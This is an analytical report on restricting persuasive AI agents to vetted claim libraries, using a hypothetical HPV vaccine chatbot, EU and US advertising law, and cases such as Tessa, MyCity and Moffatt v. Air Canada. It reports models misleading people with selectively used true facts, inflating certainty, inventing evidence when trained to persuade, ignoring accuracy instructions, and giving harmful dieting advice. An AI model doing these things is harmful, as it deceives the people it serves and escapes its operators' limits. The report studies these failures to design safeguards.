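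People are much better at recognizing paltering when they know what the speaker is hiding. Rogers and colleagues gave 100 people definitions of paltering and lying, along with scenarios that spelled out the true facts, such as the car's two breakdowns. Participants classified 86% of the palters correctly, about the same as for lies. Much of the difficulty in recognizing paltering therefore seems to be knowing what a statement leaves out.

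A closed library helps here because the judge can receive the relevant cautions along with the reply. With open retrieval, the judge must first work out what is missing. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that writes out the fact missing from a news article before assessing the article. A weak judge may fail even when given the full context. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports that open-source models often failed to compare a news preview with its full context, and so missed misleading omissions.

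### Remedies for selective use

The easiest remedy is an instruction. Giannouris and colleagues gave two small models a goal but also told them to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any. The goal's effect on framing fell by nearly two-thirds for both models, and its effect on emphasis fell by even more for one. But training that rewards only persuasion can make models less likely to follow such instructions, as it did with instructions against inventing evidence, so an operator should also build limits into the program that runs the agent.

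One way to avoid misleading people is to attach a caveat to a claim so that the program never prints the claim alone. In the HPV library, the entry that vaccination prevents about 90% of HPV-associated cancers would always end with advice that vaccinated women attend screening. The entries on licensing and doses would include the common side effects. The mother would then read: "Many girls get a sore arm, and some faint shortly after the injection. Regulators first licensed the vaccine in 2006, and doctors have since given hundreds of millions of doses."

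The clinician has to limit these caveats. If every entry ends with three warnings, parents may stop reading them or see them as a reason to refuse the vaccine. Parents also see a caveat only if the agent uses the claim it is attached to, so a father who never asks how well the vaccine works might not hear about screening.

The program can keep a checklist of facts that every parent needs and hold back the booking link until it has shown all of them. The HPV list might include the facts that the vaccine can cause fainting, that it does not treat an existing infection, that screening is still necessary, and that a girl who had a severe allergic reaction to an earlier dose should not have another. The persuading model then no longer decides whether to show these facts. The checklist also delays the booking, and some parents may give up, so it should be short.

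Requiring the agent to state certain facts would not have prevented the distortions in JANUS, where the models mentioned nearly all the adverse facts anyway. The program therefore also needs to control how the facts are presented. It could answer the parent's question first, then give any limits or risks, and then the benefits, all in the clinician's wording. If it fixed only the order, the agent could still write that there is "just" a small chance of fainting. In a long conversation, the program should also repeat the most important limits right before the booking link, because a parent may have read them 20 minutes earlier.

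No order of claims is completely neutral. Putting the risks first could frighten some parents away from a vaccine that would protect their daughters. The clinician could test two orders and keep the one that leaves parents with more accurate beliefs, even if the other leads to more bookings.

The last remedy is to vet the conclusions that parents draw as well as the claims. The experiments on conspiracy theories show why this matters, since GPT-4o still raised belief in mostly false theories after it had been told to use accurate claims. The HPV agent's main conclusion, that most girls should have the vaccine, is well supported, but parents can pick up false ones along the way. The clinician could list the likeliest:

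- A vaccinated girl will never need screening.
- The vaccine cures an HPV infection that someone already has.
- The vaccine has no side effects.

A second model could check each conversation and mark which items a reasonable parent would now believe. Whether a parent would believe a given item is a more concrete question than whether a reply is misleading, so judges may agree on it more often, though the health service would have to test that.

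Asking parents directly what they believe would be better still. The land experiment exposed the palter by asking what the seller thought the buyer would do. Before it offers an appointment, the HPV agent could ask, "Will your daughter still need screening when she is older?" If the parent says no, the program prints the entry on screening. The clinician should also read a sample of parents' own summaries of what they learned, because a fixed list of questions will miss false impressions that nobody foresaw.

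## Permitted-claim lists in advertising law and in deployed chatbots

Food companies in the European Union work under a rule much like the HPV agent's. They may make a health claim about a food only if it is on an official list. Advertising regulators in the United States let companies choose their own claims, but require them to have evidence for a claim before making it.

### How a claim gets onto the EU list

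The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006* (2006) has applied since July 2007 and covers any commercial message that "states, suggests or implies" a link between a food and health.

To add a claim, a company submits its studies and its proposed wording. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), a scientific body, has five months to check both and then publishes its opinion. The public has 30 days to comment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides with a committee of member states and must explain any draft decision that departs from EFSA's opinion.

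The company that hopes to profit from a claim can therefore propose it but has no part in approving it. Persuasive agents rarely have this separation. Even the HPV agent's clinician works for the service that wants parents to accept the vaccine.

Most claims on the list concern the normal working of the body. According to *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012), member states submitted more than 44,000 claims of this kind in January 2008, many of them duplicates. The European Commission was supposed to adopt a list by January 2010 but did so in May 2012, with 222 claims. By March 2023 the public register listed 242 authorised claims and 2,014 refused ones, according to the food law website of David Jukes at the University of Reading. That is an acceptance rate of about 11%, though the figure is rough because one authorised claim can stand for several submissions. A later draft Commission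 regulation matches the first 222 claims to 497 entries.

EFSA usually rejected a claim because the data submitted did not establish cause and effect, so some true claims have probably been refused for lack of good studies. The register gives the reason for each refusal. It would be useful for the health service to record its reasons too, because otherwise a new member of staff might add a claim that the clinician had already rejected.

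EFSA can review an authorised claim at any time, and the Commission can then change or withdraw it. But the regulation sets no regular schedule for reviewing ordinary claims.

### Conditions attached to claims, and two true claims refused

Each claim on the list comes with conditions. A company may say that betaine, a substance found in beets, "contributes to normal homocysteine metabolism" only if a portion of its product contains at least 500 mg. It must also tell customers that the benefit requires 1.5 g a day and that more than 4 g a day may significantly raise blood cholesterol. This is the same remedy as attaching a caveat to an entry in the HPV library, except that here the law requires it.

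The Commission also refused claims that fats help the body absorb certain vitamins and that sodium helps maintain normal muscle function, although EFSA had found both scientifically sound. Health authorities advise people to eat less fat and sodium, and the Commission concluded that the claims would encourage people to eat more. It considered adding warnings but decided that none would clear up the confusion.

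### How far the wording may vary

A company may reword a listed claim if the new version means the same to consumers. Ireland's food safety regulator, the FSAI, gives an example in *Wording of Health Claims*. The list says that selenium "contributes to" the normal function of the immune system. A company may write "supports" instead, but not "optimises", because that makes the claim stronger. Britain kept the list after leaving the EU. Its Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) says in *Health claims* that it expects advertisers to show why they needed to change the wording and that the change does not exaggerate the claim.

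A food company makes this judgement once for each label, while a language model that rewords its library makes it in every message. Language models also raise the certainty of a claim more often than they lower it, and regulators forbid raising it.

Keeping strictly to the official text can also make a claim hard to understand. The regulation permits a claim only if the average consumer can be expected to understand the benefit, and the average shopper is unlikely to understand homocysteine metabolism. Nutrition Insight's *Guidance on flexibility of health claim wordings needs revamp* reports that a European research project on health claims found that rewording can sometimes help consumers understand a claim with little effect on what they take it to mean. For the HPV agent, this is a reason to have the clinician approve several plain wordings and test them on parents.

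### Gaps in the list

Claims about plants and herbs are the largest gap. Jukes counts about 1,500 of them, and The Brussels Times' *Food labels are misleading, says European Court of Auditors* puts the number at around 2,000. Their scientific evaluation has been on hold since 2010, and companies may keep using them in the meantime. By either count, they far outnumber the 242 claims the Commission has authorised. An operator who lets an agent use new entries "pending review" could also end up with far more unreviewed claims in use than approved ones.

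The European Court of Auditors' *Food labelling in the EU* (2024) found that labels can confuse or mislead people and that nobody systematically tracks how well consumers understand them. It also found weaknesses in monitoring, controls and sanctions, which make it hard to know how closely companies keep to the list of permitted claims.

Permitted claims can mislead too. The auditors' example, reported by IEU Monitoring (2024), is a sugary energy bar advertised as high in protein. The claim is true, but a shopper may conclude that the bar is healthy. The regulation required the Commission to decide by January 2009 how much fat, sugar or salt would disqualify a food from carrying such claims, yet in 2024 the auditors found that EU rules still allowed them on foods high in all three.

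### The American duty to hold evidence

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they publish it. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) explains that this generally means the kind and amount of evidence that experts in the field would consider adequate. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of evidence, the company must have at least that much, according to the FTC's answers to common questions.

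The duty extends to what an advertisement implies. Today's Dietitian gives an example from the agency's guidelines, in which a vitamin company advertises that 90% of cardiologists take its product. Even if the figure is correct, customers will probably infer that the vitamin is good for the heart, so the company needs evidence for that as well, whether or not it meant to imply it.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression. A company may add a disclosure to prevent a misunderstanding, but the disclosure is insufficient if even a "significant minority" of consumers are still misled, as Jones Day's *FTC Overhauls and Expands 25-Year-Old Health Products Advertising Compliance Guide* (2023) explains. By this standard, the HPV agent's reply about licensing and doses would fail if one mother in five concluded that the vaccine had no side effects, although the clinician had approved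 every word. (One in five is only an illustration, and the FTC's rules concern products for sale.)

The two systems differ most in how they treat a new claim. Say a company has just finished a trial showing that its oat drink lowers cholesterol. Under the EU list, it must apply and wait about seven months, if EFSA and the Commission both meet their deadlines. Under the American rule, it can advertise the result the next day if experts would accept the trial. But if the trial is poor, EFSA can stop the claim before any customer reads it, whereas an American advertisement may run until the FTC or a competitor challenges it.

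A list is also much easier to enforce with software, which can compare a sentence with 242 permitted claims, however imperfectly, without evaluating any nutritional science. The American rule requires someone to judge the evidence for each new claim.

An agent using open retrieval that finds a web page three seconds before it replies technically has a source before making its claim. But no expert has considered whether the page is adequate evidence, and audits of cited sources suggest that the page often does not contain the claim. To meet the American duty to have adequate evidence before making a claim, an operator would have to judge the evidence during the conversation or decide in advance what the agent may say. The second option amounts to a closed library, at least for medical claims.

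Neither system covers election campaigns, so the operators of canvassing bots would have to adopt such limits voluntarily.

### Tessa

The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa began with a closed library. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and elsewhere adapted an established prevention programme into an introduction and eight scripted conversations, which ran on software from the company X2AI, later called Cass. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, helped fund the work.

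*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the chatbot Tessa, which 2,409 people used. The team reviewed up to 52,129 user comments over six months and found that prewritten praise could do harm. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back. Another user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recall feeling confident.

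These replies were all written in advance and contained no false factual claims, but the writers had not foreseen the messages they would be answering. They replaced most of the praise with neutral phrases and used software that classified a message's tone to choose between replies. In the last 26,305 lines of user comments, they found only a few minor errors. Reading the transcripts took at most 60 hours in total. Chan and colleagues advised continuing the reviews even after a chatbot was finished, because any later change could introduce new faults.

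The scripted version then did fairly well in a trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022). Concern about weight and shape fell more among women who used Tessa than among those on a waiting list, by 0.20 standard deviations after three months and 0.19 after six. Tessa users also had about twice the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder. Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. Because the comparison group received no intervention, the trial cannot show whether Tessa worked better than a leaflet would have.

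In 2022, Cass added a feature that let Tessa generate new answers to questions. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the feature was part of a "systems upgrade" covered by NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have approved it.

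In May 2023, as NEDA was closing its human helpline and promoting Tessa, Sharon Maxwell tried the chatbot. Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, asked how it supported people like her. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after she sent it screenshots.

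That advice resembles what many ordinary weight-loss programmes tell their customers, and a fact-checker might have passed it, but it was dangerous for the people reading it. A reviewer therefore has to approve a claim for a particular audience, and an operator who reuses a library for a different audience needs a new review.

In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity reported that Tessa had told her to choose healthy snacks over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws said this text was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the original team, said her team had not written it. If the program had recorded which library entry produced each message, who approved it and when, they could have quickly found out where the text came from.

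*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues instead that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of messages, and cites its misplaced praise as evidence. But Chan and colleagues attribute that praise to fixed replies, and their remedy included tone detection. Only the generative feature could have written an unscripted calorie target.

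Scripted chatbots for eating disorders remain in use. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (2026) reports high satisfaction among users who answered a survey about one of them.

### MyCity

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. Wilkins's *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC’s Disastrous AI Chatbot* reports that it ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and was meant to use information published by the city's small-business department. Like the Chinese HPV chatbot, it generated its answers from official material, but the city had not had experts verify each item for use in the chatbot.

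Reporters tested New York City's AI chatbot in early 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with federal housing vouchers. It also said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It is unclear whether the model misread official pages or relied on its training data. Either way, a business owner who acted on these answers because they came from the city would have broken the law.

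New York City added disclaimers, improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the questions the chatbot would accept. Los Angeles had avoided the problem by running its chatbots on curated content without a language model, according to *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024).

The chatbot was still unreliable nearly two years later. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) describes a test in which auditors asked how to dispose of business rubbish. The chatbot replied that it had no information, but gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. A prewritten library can have the same matching failures, but the answer it retrieves is the same each time.

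The city said the chatbot's accuracy was above 95%, but its auditors found that the city had divided by the wrong number of questions. The auditors' corrected figures for August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%, and these still relied on the city's own judgement of which answers were accurate.

User ratings were also inconclusive. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors stressed that 71% of the ratings were negative, while the city divided the negative ratings by all responses and got about 2%. The 71% figure probably overstates the share of bad answers, because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating. The city's calculation counts every unrated answer as satisfactory, including any wrong answer that a user believed.

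In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. By 4 February the city had taken down the chatbot, which had never left its test phase.

### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

When MyCity was new, New York City's small-business commissioner, Kevin Kim, told a panel about a customer who had sued Air Canada over its chatbot's advice. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

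The customer, Jake Moffatt, had needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes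 from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The chatbot's message included a link to the correct policy. Rivers decided that the link did not help the airline, because customers had no reason to trust one part of its website more than another and should not have to check them against each other. An operator therefore cannot rely on a citation to excuse a false statement, especially when the cited page contradicts it.

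The ruling has limits. Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal, not a court, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the case is no evidence about language models in particular. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the ruling leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer could protect an operator.

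Moffatt won by showing that the airline had been negligent in not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An operator that vets its claims, checks its agent's drafts and reads its transcripts would have a better defence, even if an error slipped through, than one that didn't notice a supplier rewriting its chatbot.

Moffatt also had to prove that he relied on the statement and lost money as a result, which was easy to do with two airline tickets. A parent who turned down a vaccine, or a voter who changed candidates, would find it much harder to prove a loss from a false claim. Such lawsuits are therefore likely to deter errors about fares and refunds more than errors in persuasion.

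## When a limit on claims works as a guarantee of honesty

The case for a closed library is that a reply contains no false claims if every library item is true today and every claim in the reply follows from one of those items. This holds however a developer trained the model, because nothing false can follow from something true.

"Follows" means entailment, as in the output check, and applies to the claim as the listener will understand it. Suppose the HPV library contains the claim that the vaccine is safe for almost all girls. "It is safe for your daughter" doesn't follow, because she could be one of the few with a severe allergy to an ingredient.

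Checkers usually label a claim as either supported or unsupported, but *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) proposes more detailed labels for how a source relates to a statement. An operator who relies on the proof needs to decide which of these relations to allow. Exact copies and correct calculations are safe, but plausible generalisations are not.

Most of the failures in earlier cases broke one of the two premises:

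| Failure | Premise it broke |
|---|---|
| A model trained to win trials invented a confession | Every claim follows from the library |
| A paraphrase changed "may help" to "helps" | Every claim follows from the library |
| Tessa gave calorie targets after its vendor added generated replies | Every claim follows from the library |
| The London vaccine chatbot's argument about herd immunity went out of date | Every item is true today |
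| Tessa praised a user who had written "Don't eat" | Neither |
| The HPV agent answered a question about side effects with the licensing date and the number of doses | Neither |

The HPV agent's reply about licensing shows why the proof does not cover the net impression. A mother who reads it assumes that the agent would have mentioned any side effects. That assumption is false, but it isn't one of the reply's claims. Costello and colleagues similarly distinguish the "local" truth of each claim in an argument from the "global" truth of its conclusion, and suggest that the two may be only weakly related.

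The proof also doesn't require the agent to be useful. An agent that never answers makes no false claims.

### An error budget for 12 claims

No real library meets both premises perfectly, so an operator needs to know how often a false claim will get through. The table shows the chance that a conversation with 12 claims contains at least one false claim, using the compounding formula for bad citations. The last two columns add stale claims, again assuming 10% of the library's claims go out of date each year.

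| Design | False claims, ignoring staleness | Chance of at least one in 12 | With quarterly review | With annual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim replies | 0.5% | 6% | 19% | 49% |
| Free wording with an output check | 0.9% | 10% | 23% | 52% |
| Model's memory with an instruction to be accurate | 4.0% | 39% | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Only some of these inputs come from measurements. Costello and colleagues counted an average of 12.0 checkable claims per conversation when they told GPT-4o to be accurate, and rated 4.0% of its claims false when it argued against conspiracy theories. The instruction to be accurate made little difference, since the figure was 4.5% without it. The researchers counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, so a stricter standard would give a higher figure.

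The 0.5% vetting error, or one wrong entry in 200, is an assumption. The extra 0.4% for errors that free wording introduces and the output check misses is also an assumption, and probably an optimistic one. A checker with the average performance that Hobbs and Hinson report would reduce errors to 0.4% only if no more than about 1.4% of the drafted claims were unsupported. *FinGround* (2026) describes a system that checks answers about finance claim by claim and still has an average hallucination rate of 4.1%. If free wording added errors to the HPV agent at that rate, the chance of a false claim would be about 43%, slightly higher than for the model working from memory. Rewording a sentence about a vaccine should be easier, though, because financial questions often involve tables and calculations.

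With annual review, stale claims outnumber vetting errors once more than 1% of claims go out of date each year. If 10% do, this happens when reviews are more than about five weeks apart. The table's comparison between an annually reviewed library and the model's memory is unfair to the library, which comes out worse. The 4.0% for memory comes from conversations that were mostly about old conspiracy theories, and a model relying on memory would also make more mistakes on a subject where a tenth of the facts change each year.

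The chances also depend on the number of claims in a conversation. Conversations in *Just the facts* averaged about 28 claims when the conspiracy theory was false, of which roughly 11 were specific statements of fact. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found a median of 7 checkable claims per conversation with a newer model. Before accounting for staleness, the three chances fall to 3%, 6% and 25% for 7 claims and rise to 12%, 20% and 64% for 25.

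An operator who wants to persuade has a reason to allow more claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Errors also spread differently in the two designs, which the averages don't show. A library of 60 entries with a 0.5% error rate has about a 74% chance of containing no errors. If one entry is wrong and each conversation uses 12 entries at random, about one parent in five will read it. The clinician can then correct it for everyone after a single complaint. A model that words its own claims can make a different mistake in each conversation, so correcting one does little to prevent others.

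### Statistical guarantees

Some researchers offer a weaker guarantee that doesn't need a library. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines a method called conformal prediction. A program scores each claim in a draft and deletes those below a threshold. Developers set the threshold using examples that someone has already labelled as true or false, so that

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

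where α is the error rate the operator will accept. If α is 5% for each reply, up to one reply in 20 may contain a false claim. Over 12 replies, the chance of at least one could reach about 46%, if the errors are independent.

The guarantee holds only while new questions resemble the labelled examples. The researchers found it fragile when the questions changed or retrieval brought in distracting text. A rumour about a vaccine batch would change parents' questions overnight, just when a false reply could do the most harm. The filter can also meet its target by deleting nearly everything, so the researchers measured how often it left any answer.

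The labels may also be wrong. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a language model to label claims and acknowledges that the results inherit the model's mistakes. Such mistakes can be common. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), only 45% to 51% of the claims that an automatic verifier flagged were real hallucinations. Some of the other flags were verifier errors, and some came from mismatched guideline versions.

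A product's name can overstate what its method guarantees. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) tests a program that looks for a reply's values in the source, accepting approximate as well as exact matches. The program withholds replies based on a threshold that the developers chose using 15,090 example responses, so its reliability is statistical. Even an exact match for a value such as "90%" shows only that the value appears somewhere in the source, not that it refers to the same thing.

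### Six conditions

A closed library comes close to the formal guarantee under six conditions:

- The facts are stable, or someone reviews them faster than they change. Otherwise the items stop being true.
- The library has good coverage. The proof doesn't require this, but an operator whose agent keeps failing to answer will be tempted to let it improvise.
- A program outside the persuading model enforces the limit, because training for persuasion can teach a model to ignore its instructions.
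- The person who vets the claims controls every change to the agent, including software upgrades by a supplier.
- The agent's main conclusion is defensible, meaning that a well-informed person who also saw the evidence left out of the library could reasonably accept it.
- The agent may say "I don't know". If it has to answer every question, it will stretch an entry to fit.

The conclusion must be defensible because true claims can still leave an unfair impression. Even when told to be accurate, GPT-4o made a larger share of false claims when it argued for conspiracy theories (5.9%) than when it argued against them (4.0%). Over 12 claims, that raises the chance of at least one false claim from 39% to 52%. Listeners can't be relied on to resist a bad conclusion. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, language models were equally persuasive for true and false answers when people had little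 confidence in their own answers.

### Testing the conditions on four agents

Any operator can put the limit in a separate program, control upgrades and let the agent admit ignorance. The other three conditions depend largely on the subject:

| Agent | Stable facts | Good coverage | Defensible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV agent | Mostly | Yes, for common worries | Yes |
| Fundraising agent | Partly | Partly | Depends on the request |
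| Candidate's agent | Few | Poor | Disputed |
| Breaking-news agent | No | Poor at first | Only if it is modest |

The HPV agent comes closest to meeting all six. A program can fill in prices and appointments from the booking system, and a nurse can take the questions that the library doesn't cover. The remaining danger is that the agent will use true entries selectively. Guarding against this requires attaching caveats to the entries and checking what parents have come to believe.

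A fundraising agent could meet the conditions for a narrow set of claims, such as how much a scholarship costs or what last year's donations paid for. The university's finance office could check these against audited accounts. Marketing copy is a poor substitute for the accounts because its purpose is to attract donors. Someone can check the conclusion "your gift will pay for a scholarship", but "this is the best use of your money" depends on the donor's values and on charities that the library probably doesn't cover.

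For a candidate's agent, the guarantee covers much less. A campaign can ensure that every statement about its candidate's voting record is true, and voters would benefit from that. But the campaign chose which records to include, and the election is about whether people should vote for the candidate. Facts also change daily, and voters will ask about the opponent. Such an agent can honestly present itself as an advocate that makes only vetted claims, but not as a fair guide to the election. It should rely on official records for questions about where and when to vote.

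*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports two breaking-news experiments, one after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and one after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, the researchers wrote a small collection of information into the model's instructions, separating confirmed facts, claims that investigators had debunked, and open questions, such as the motive of the gunman who shot at Trump. In the Trump experiment, this collection was the model's only source about the event.

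Conversations with the model lowered people's belief in their own conspiracy theory more than a fact sheet did, by 5.6 points on a 100-point scale in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points in the Kirk experiment. A small library can therefore support a persuasive agent within days of an event, though the facts need constant review.

The weak point in the Kirk experiment was that no separate program stopped the model from contradicting the library. The instructions also let the model search the web, but only to verify facts. In 34 conversations, it denied that anyone had murdered Kirk, even though the library contained the right fact. That is about 3% of the roughly 1,000 conversations about the killing, if all 34 were among them.

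The conclusion also has to match what people know at the time. The researchers acknowledge that some unfolding events may turn out to be real conspiracies. A few days after a shooting, "nobody has produced evidence of a plot" is defensible, while "there was no plot" may not be.

### Combining a library with search

An operator can add search to a closed library without letting the agent repeat whatever it finds. The safest way is to use search only to propose new entries. When a parent asks something the library doesn't cover, the agent offers a call from the nurse. A second program then searches for possible answers and sends them, with their sources, to the clinician.

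The proof still holds because no proposal reaches a parent before the clinician approves it. Suppose 1,000 parents ask 12 questions each and the library covers 98% of the questions. That leaves 240 unanswered, or 60 hours of work at 15 minutes each. If only 40 of those are distinct, the work takes 10 hours. A busy clinician may start approving whatever the search program suggests, so the program should also look for evidence against each proposed claim.

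Search can also help the agent understand an objection. If a mother mentions "what happened at that school in Leeds", the library may contain a suitable entry that the agent can't identify without knowing the rumour. A model could search the web and return only an entry number or "no match", and the program would then print the approved text. A false web page could lead the model to pick the wrong entry, but it couldn't add a claim to the reply. The agent should not summarise the rumour, because the summary would be an unvetted claim.

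The program could also let search withhold entries but never add them. Before printing the entry on age limits, it would check the health agency's page and hold the entry back if the two disagreed. This makes outdated claims less likely without adding unvetted ones. Someone who published misleading pages could still cause the program to withhold true entries, so it should consult only a few trusted sites.

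Labelling live claims as unvetted is the weakest combination. Suppose a conversation contains ten verbatim claims with a 0.5% error rate and two live claims with an assumed 5% error rate. The chance of at least one false claim is about 14%, compared with 6% if all 12 are verbatim. The label helps only if parents notice it and treat those claims differently. It works much better for a clinic's opening hours, which a parent can confirm by phone, than for a claim about side effects.

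### "Truthful AI"

A closed library is one operator's private rule, while *Truthful AI* (Owain Evans and colleagues, 2021) proposes standards for AI statements in general. It distinguishes an honest system, which says what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids saying what is false. An outsider can judge truthfulness from the statements alone, without working out what a model believes.

The proposed standard is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that AI systems at the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard can therefore become stricter as the technology improves. It always allows a system to stay silent.

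The paper proposes institutions to evaluate systems. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would judge disputed statements once people were using it. For the HPV agent, the clinician acts as a certifier, but nobody outside the health service acts as an adjudicator.

The standard is looser than a closed library because it permits any statement that isn't negligently false, so it would allow open retrieval if the agent took enough care with its sources. It doesn't directly forbid misleading people with true statements, but the paper suggests a partial remedy called truthfulness amplification, in which users ask a truthful system about its own earlier statements. A mother could ask, "Have you left out anything that would change my mind?" An agent restricted to verbatim entries can't assess its own replies, but the program could respond by printing every caution it hasn't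 yet shown her.

*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, argues that an institution can only require statements to pass its own credibility checks, because it cannot enforce truth itself. Developers would then have a reason to satisfy those checks, which is not always the same as being right. The post suggests that a name like "Credible AI" would probably lead to less misplaced trust than "Truthful AI". The same objection applies to closed libraries, where "our clinicians approved every claim" is a more accurate promise than "every claim is true".

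### Who controls the library

Whoever vets the library decides what counts as true for everyone who talks to the agent. *Truthful AI* warns that political interests could capture the bodies that judge AI statements and use them for censorship and propaganda. In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argues that fact-checkers already have this kind of power because they choose which statements to check, which experts to consult and how strictly to read a claim. As an example, the contributor says fact-checkers took a sweeping claim by Donald Trump literally and rated it false because of a few exceptions, but read a similar claim by Joe Biden loosely and called it an exaggeration.

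The HPV clinician has the same discretion. "The vaccine is safe" is true on an ordinary reading but false on a strict one, since a few people have severe allergic reactions. The clinician also decides which claims to leave out of the library, and parents cannot see those decisions.

One reply is to publish the whole library, including rejected claims and the reasons for rejecting them, as the EU does for health claims on food. Critics could then find errors and gaps. They would still need conversation records to see which entries the agent chooses for which people.

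Outside auditors can examine those records. New York's comptroller found that the city had overstated its chatbot's accuracy, which users could not have discovered from their own chats. An audit is less convincing if the operator picks the auditor and can end the contract after a bad report.

The operator can also let people appeal, with a deadline and a reviewer who did not approve the original entry. A parent could challenge an entry on side effects, or a patients' group could ask for a missing one. Organised groups would probably use appeals more than ordinary parents, so the reviewer should decide based on the evidence, not the number of complaints.

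Commenters discussing *Truthful AI* on the Alignment Forum considered having several competing evaluation bodies that people could choose among. One worried that this would divide the internet into separate regimes of censorship and propaganda, and suggested instead regulating AI systems built to persuade.

The objection is more serious the more one library controls. A health service that limits its own agent leaves parents free to read and hear anything else, but if a law made every chatbot use the same library, one mistaken or politically motivated decision would affect them all. A strict limit on claims is therefore easiest to defend when it applies to a single operator's agent and that operator is held responsible for the errors.

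### The case for open retrieval

Supporters of open retrieval can argue that a closed library can also misinform people. An agent limited to its library may repeat last year's eligibility rule when a search would have found the new one. This matters most for elections and other subjects that change faster than staff can vet new claims.

Refusing to answer can also do harm. A father who hears "I have no checked answer to that" may search the web himself and believe the first page he finds. Even an imperfect agent might choose a better page. This argument for open retrieval is weaker when a nurse can call him back the same day, or when the agent is trying to persuade him and may search only for pages that support its side.

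Open retrieval can also reduce an operator's control over the evidence. If the agent links to several independent pages, the father can see where they disagree and does not have to trust the health service's selection. A closed library can include links too, but the operator chose all of them. The advantage of open retrieval depends on whether the agent shows sources that count against its position, whether those pages contain what the agent attributes to them, and whether the father opens them.
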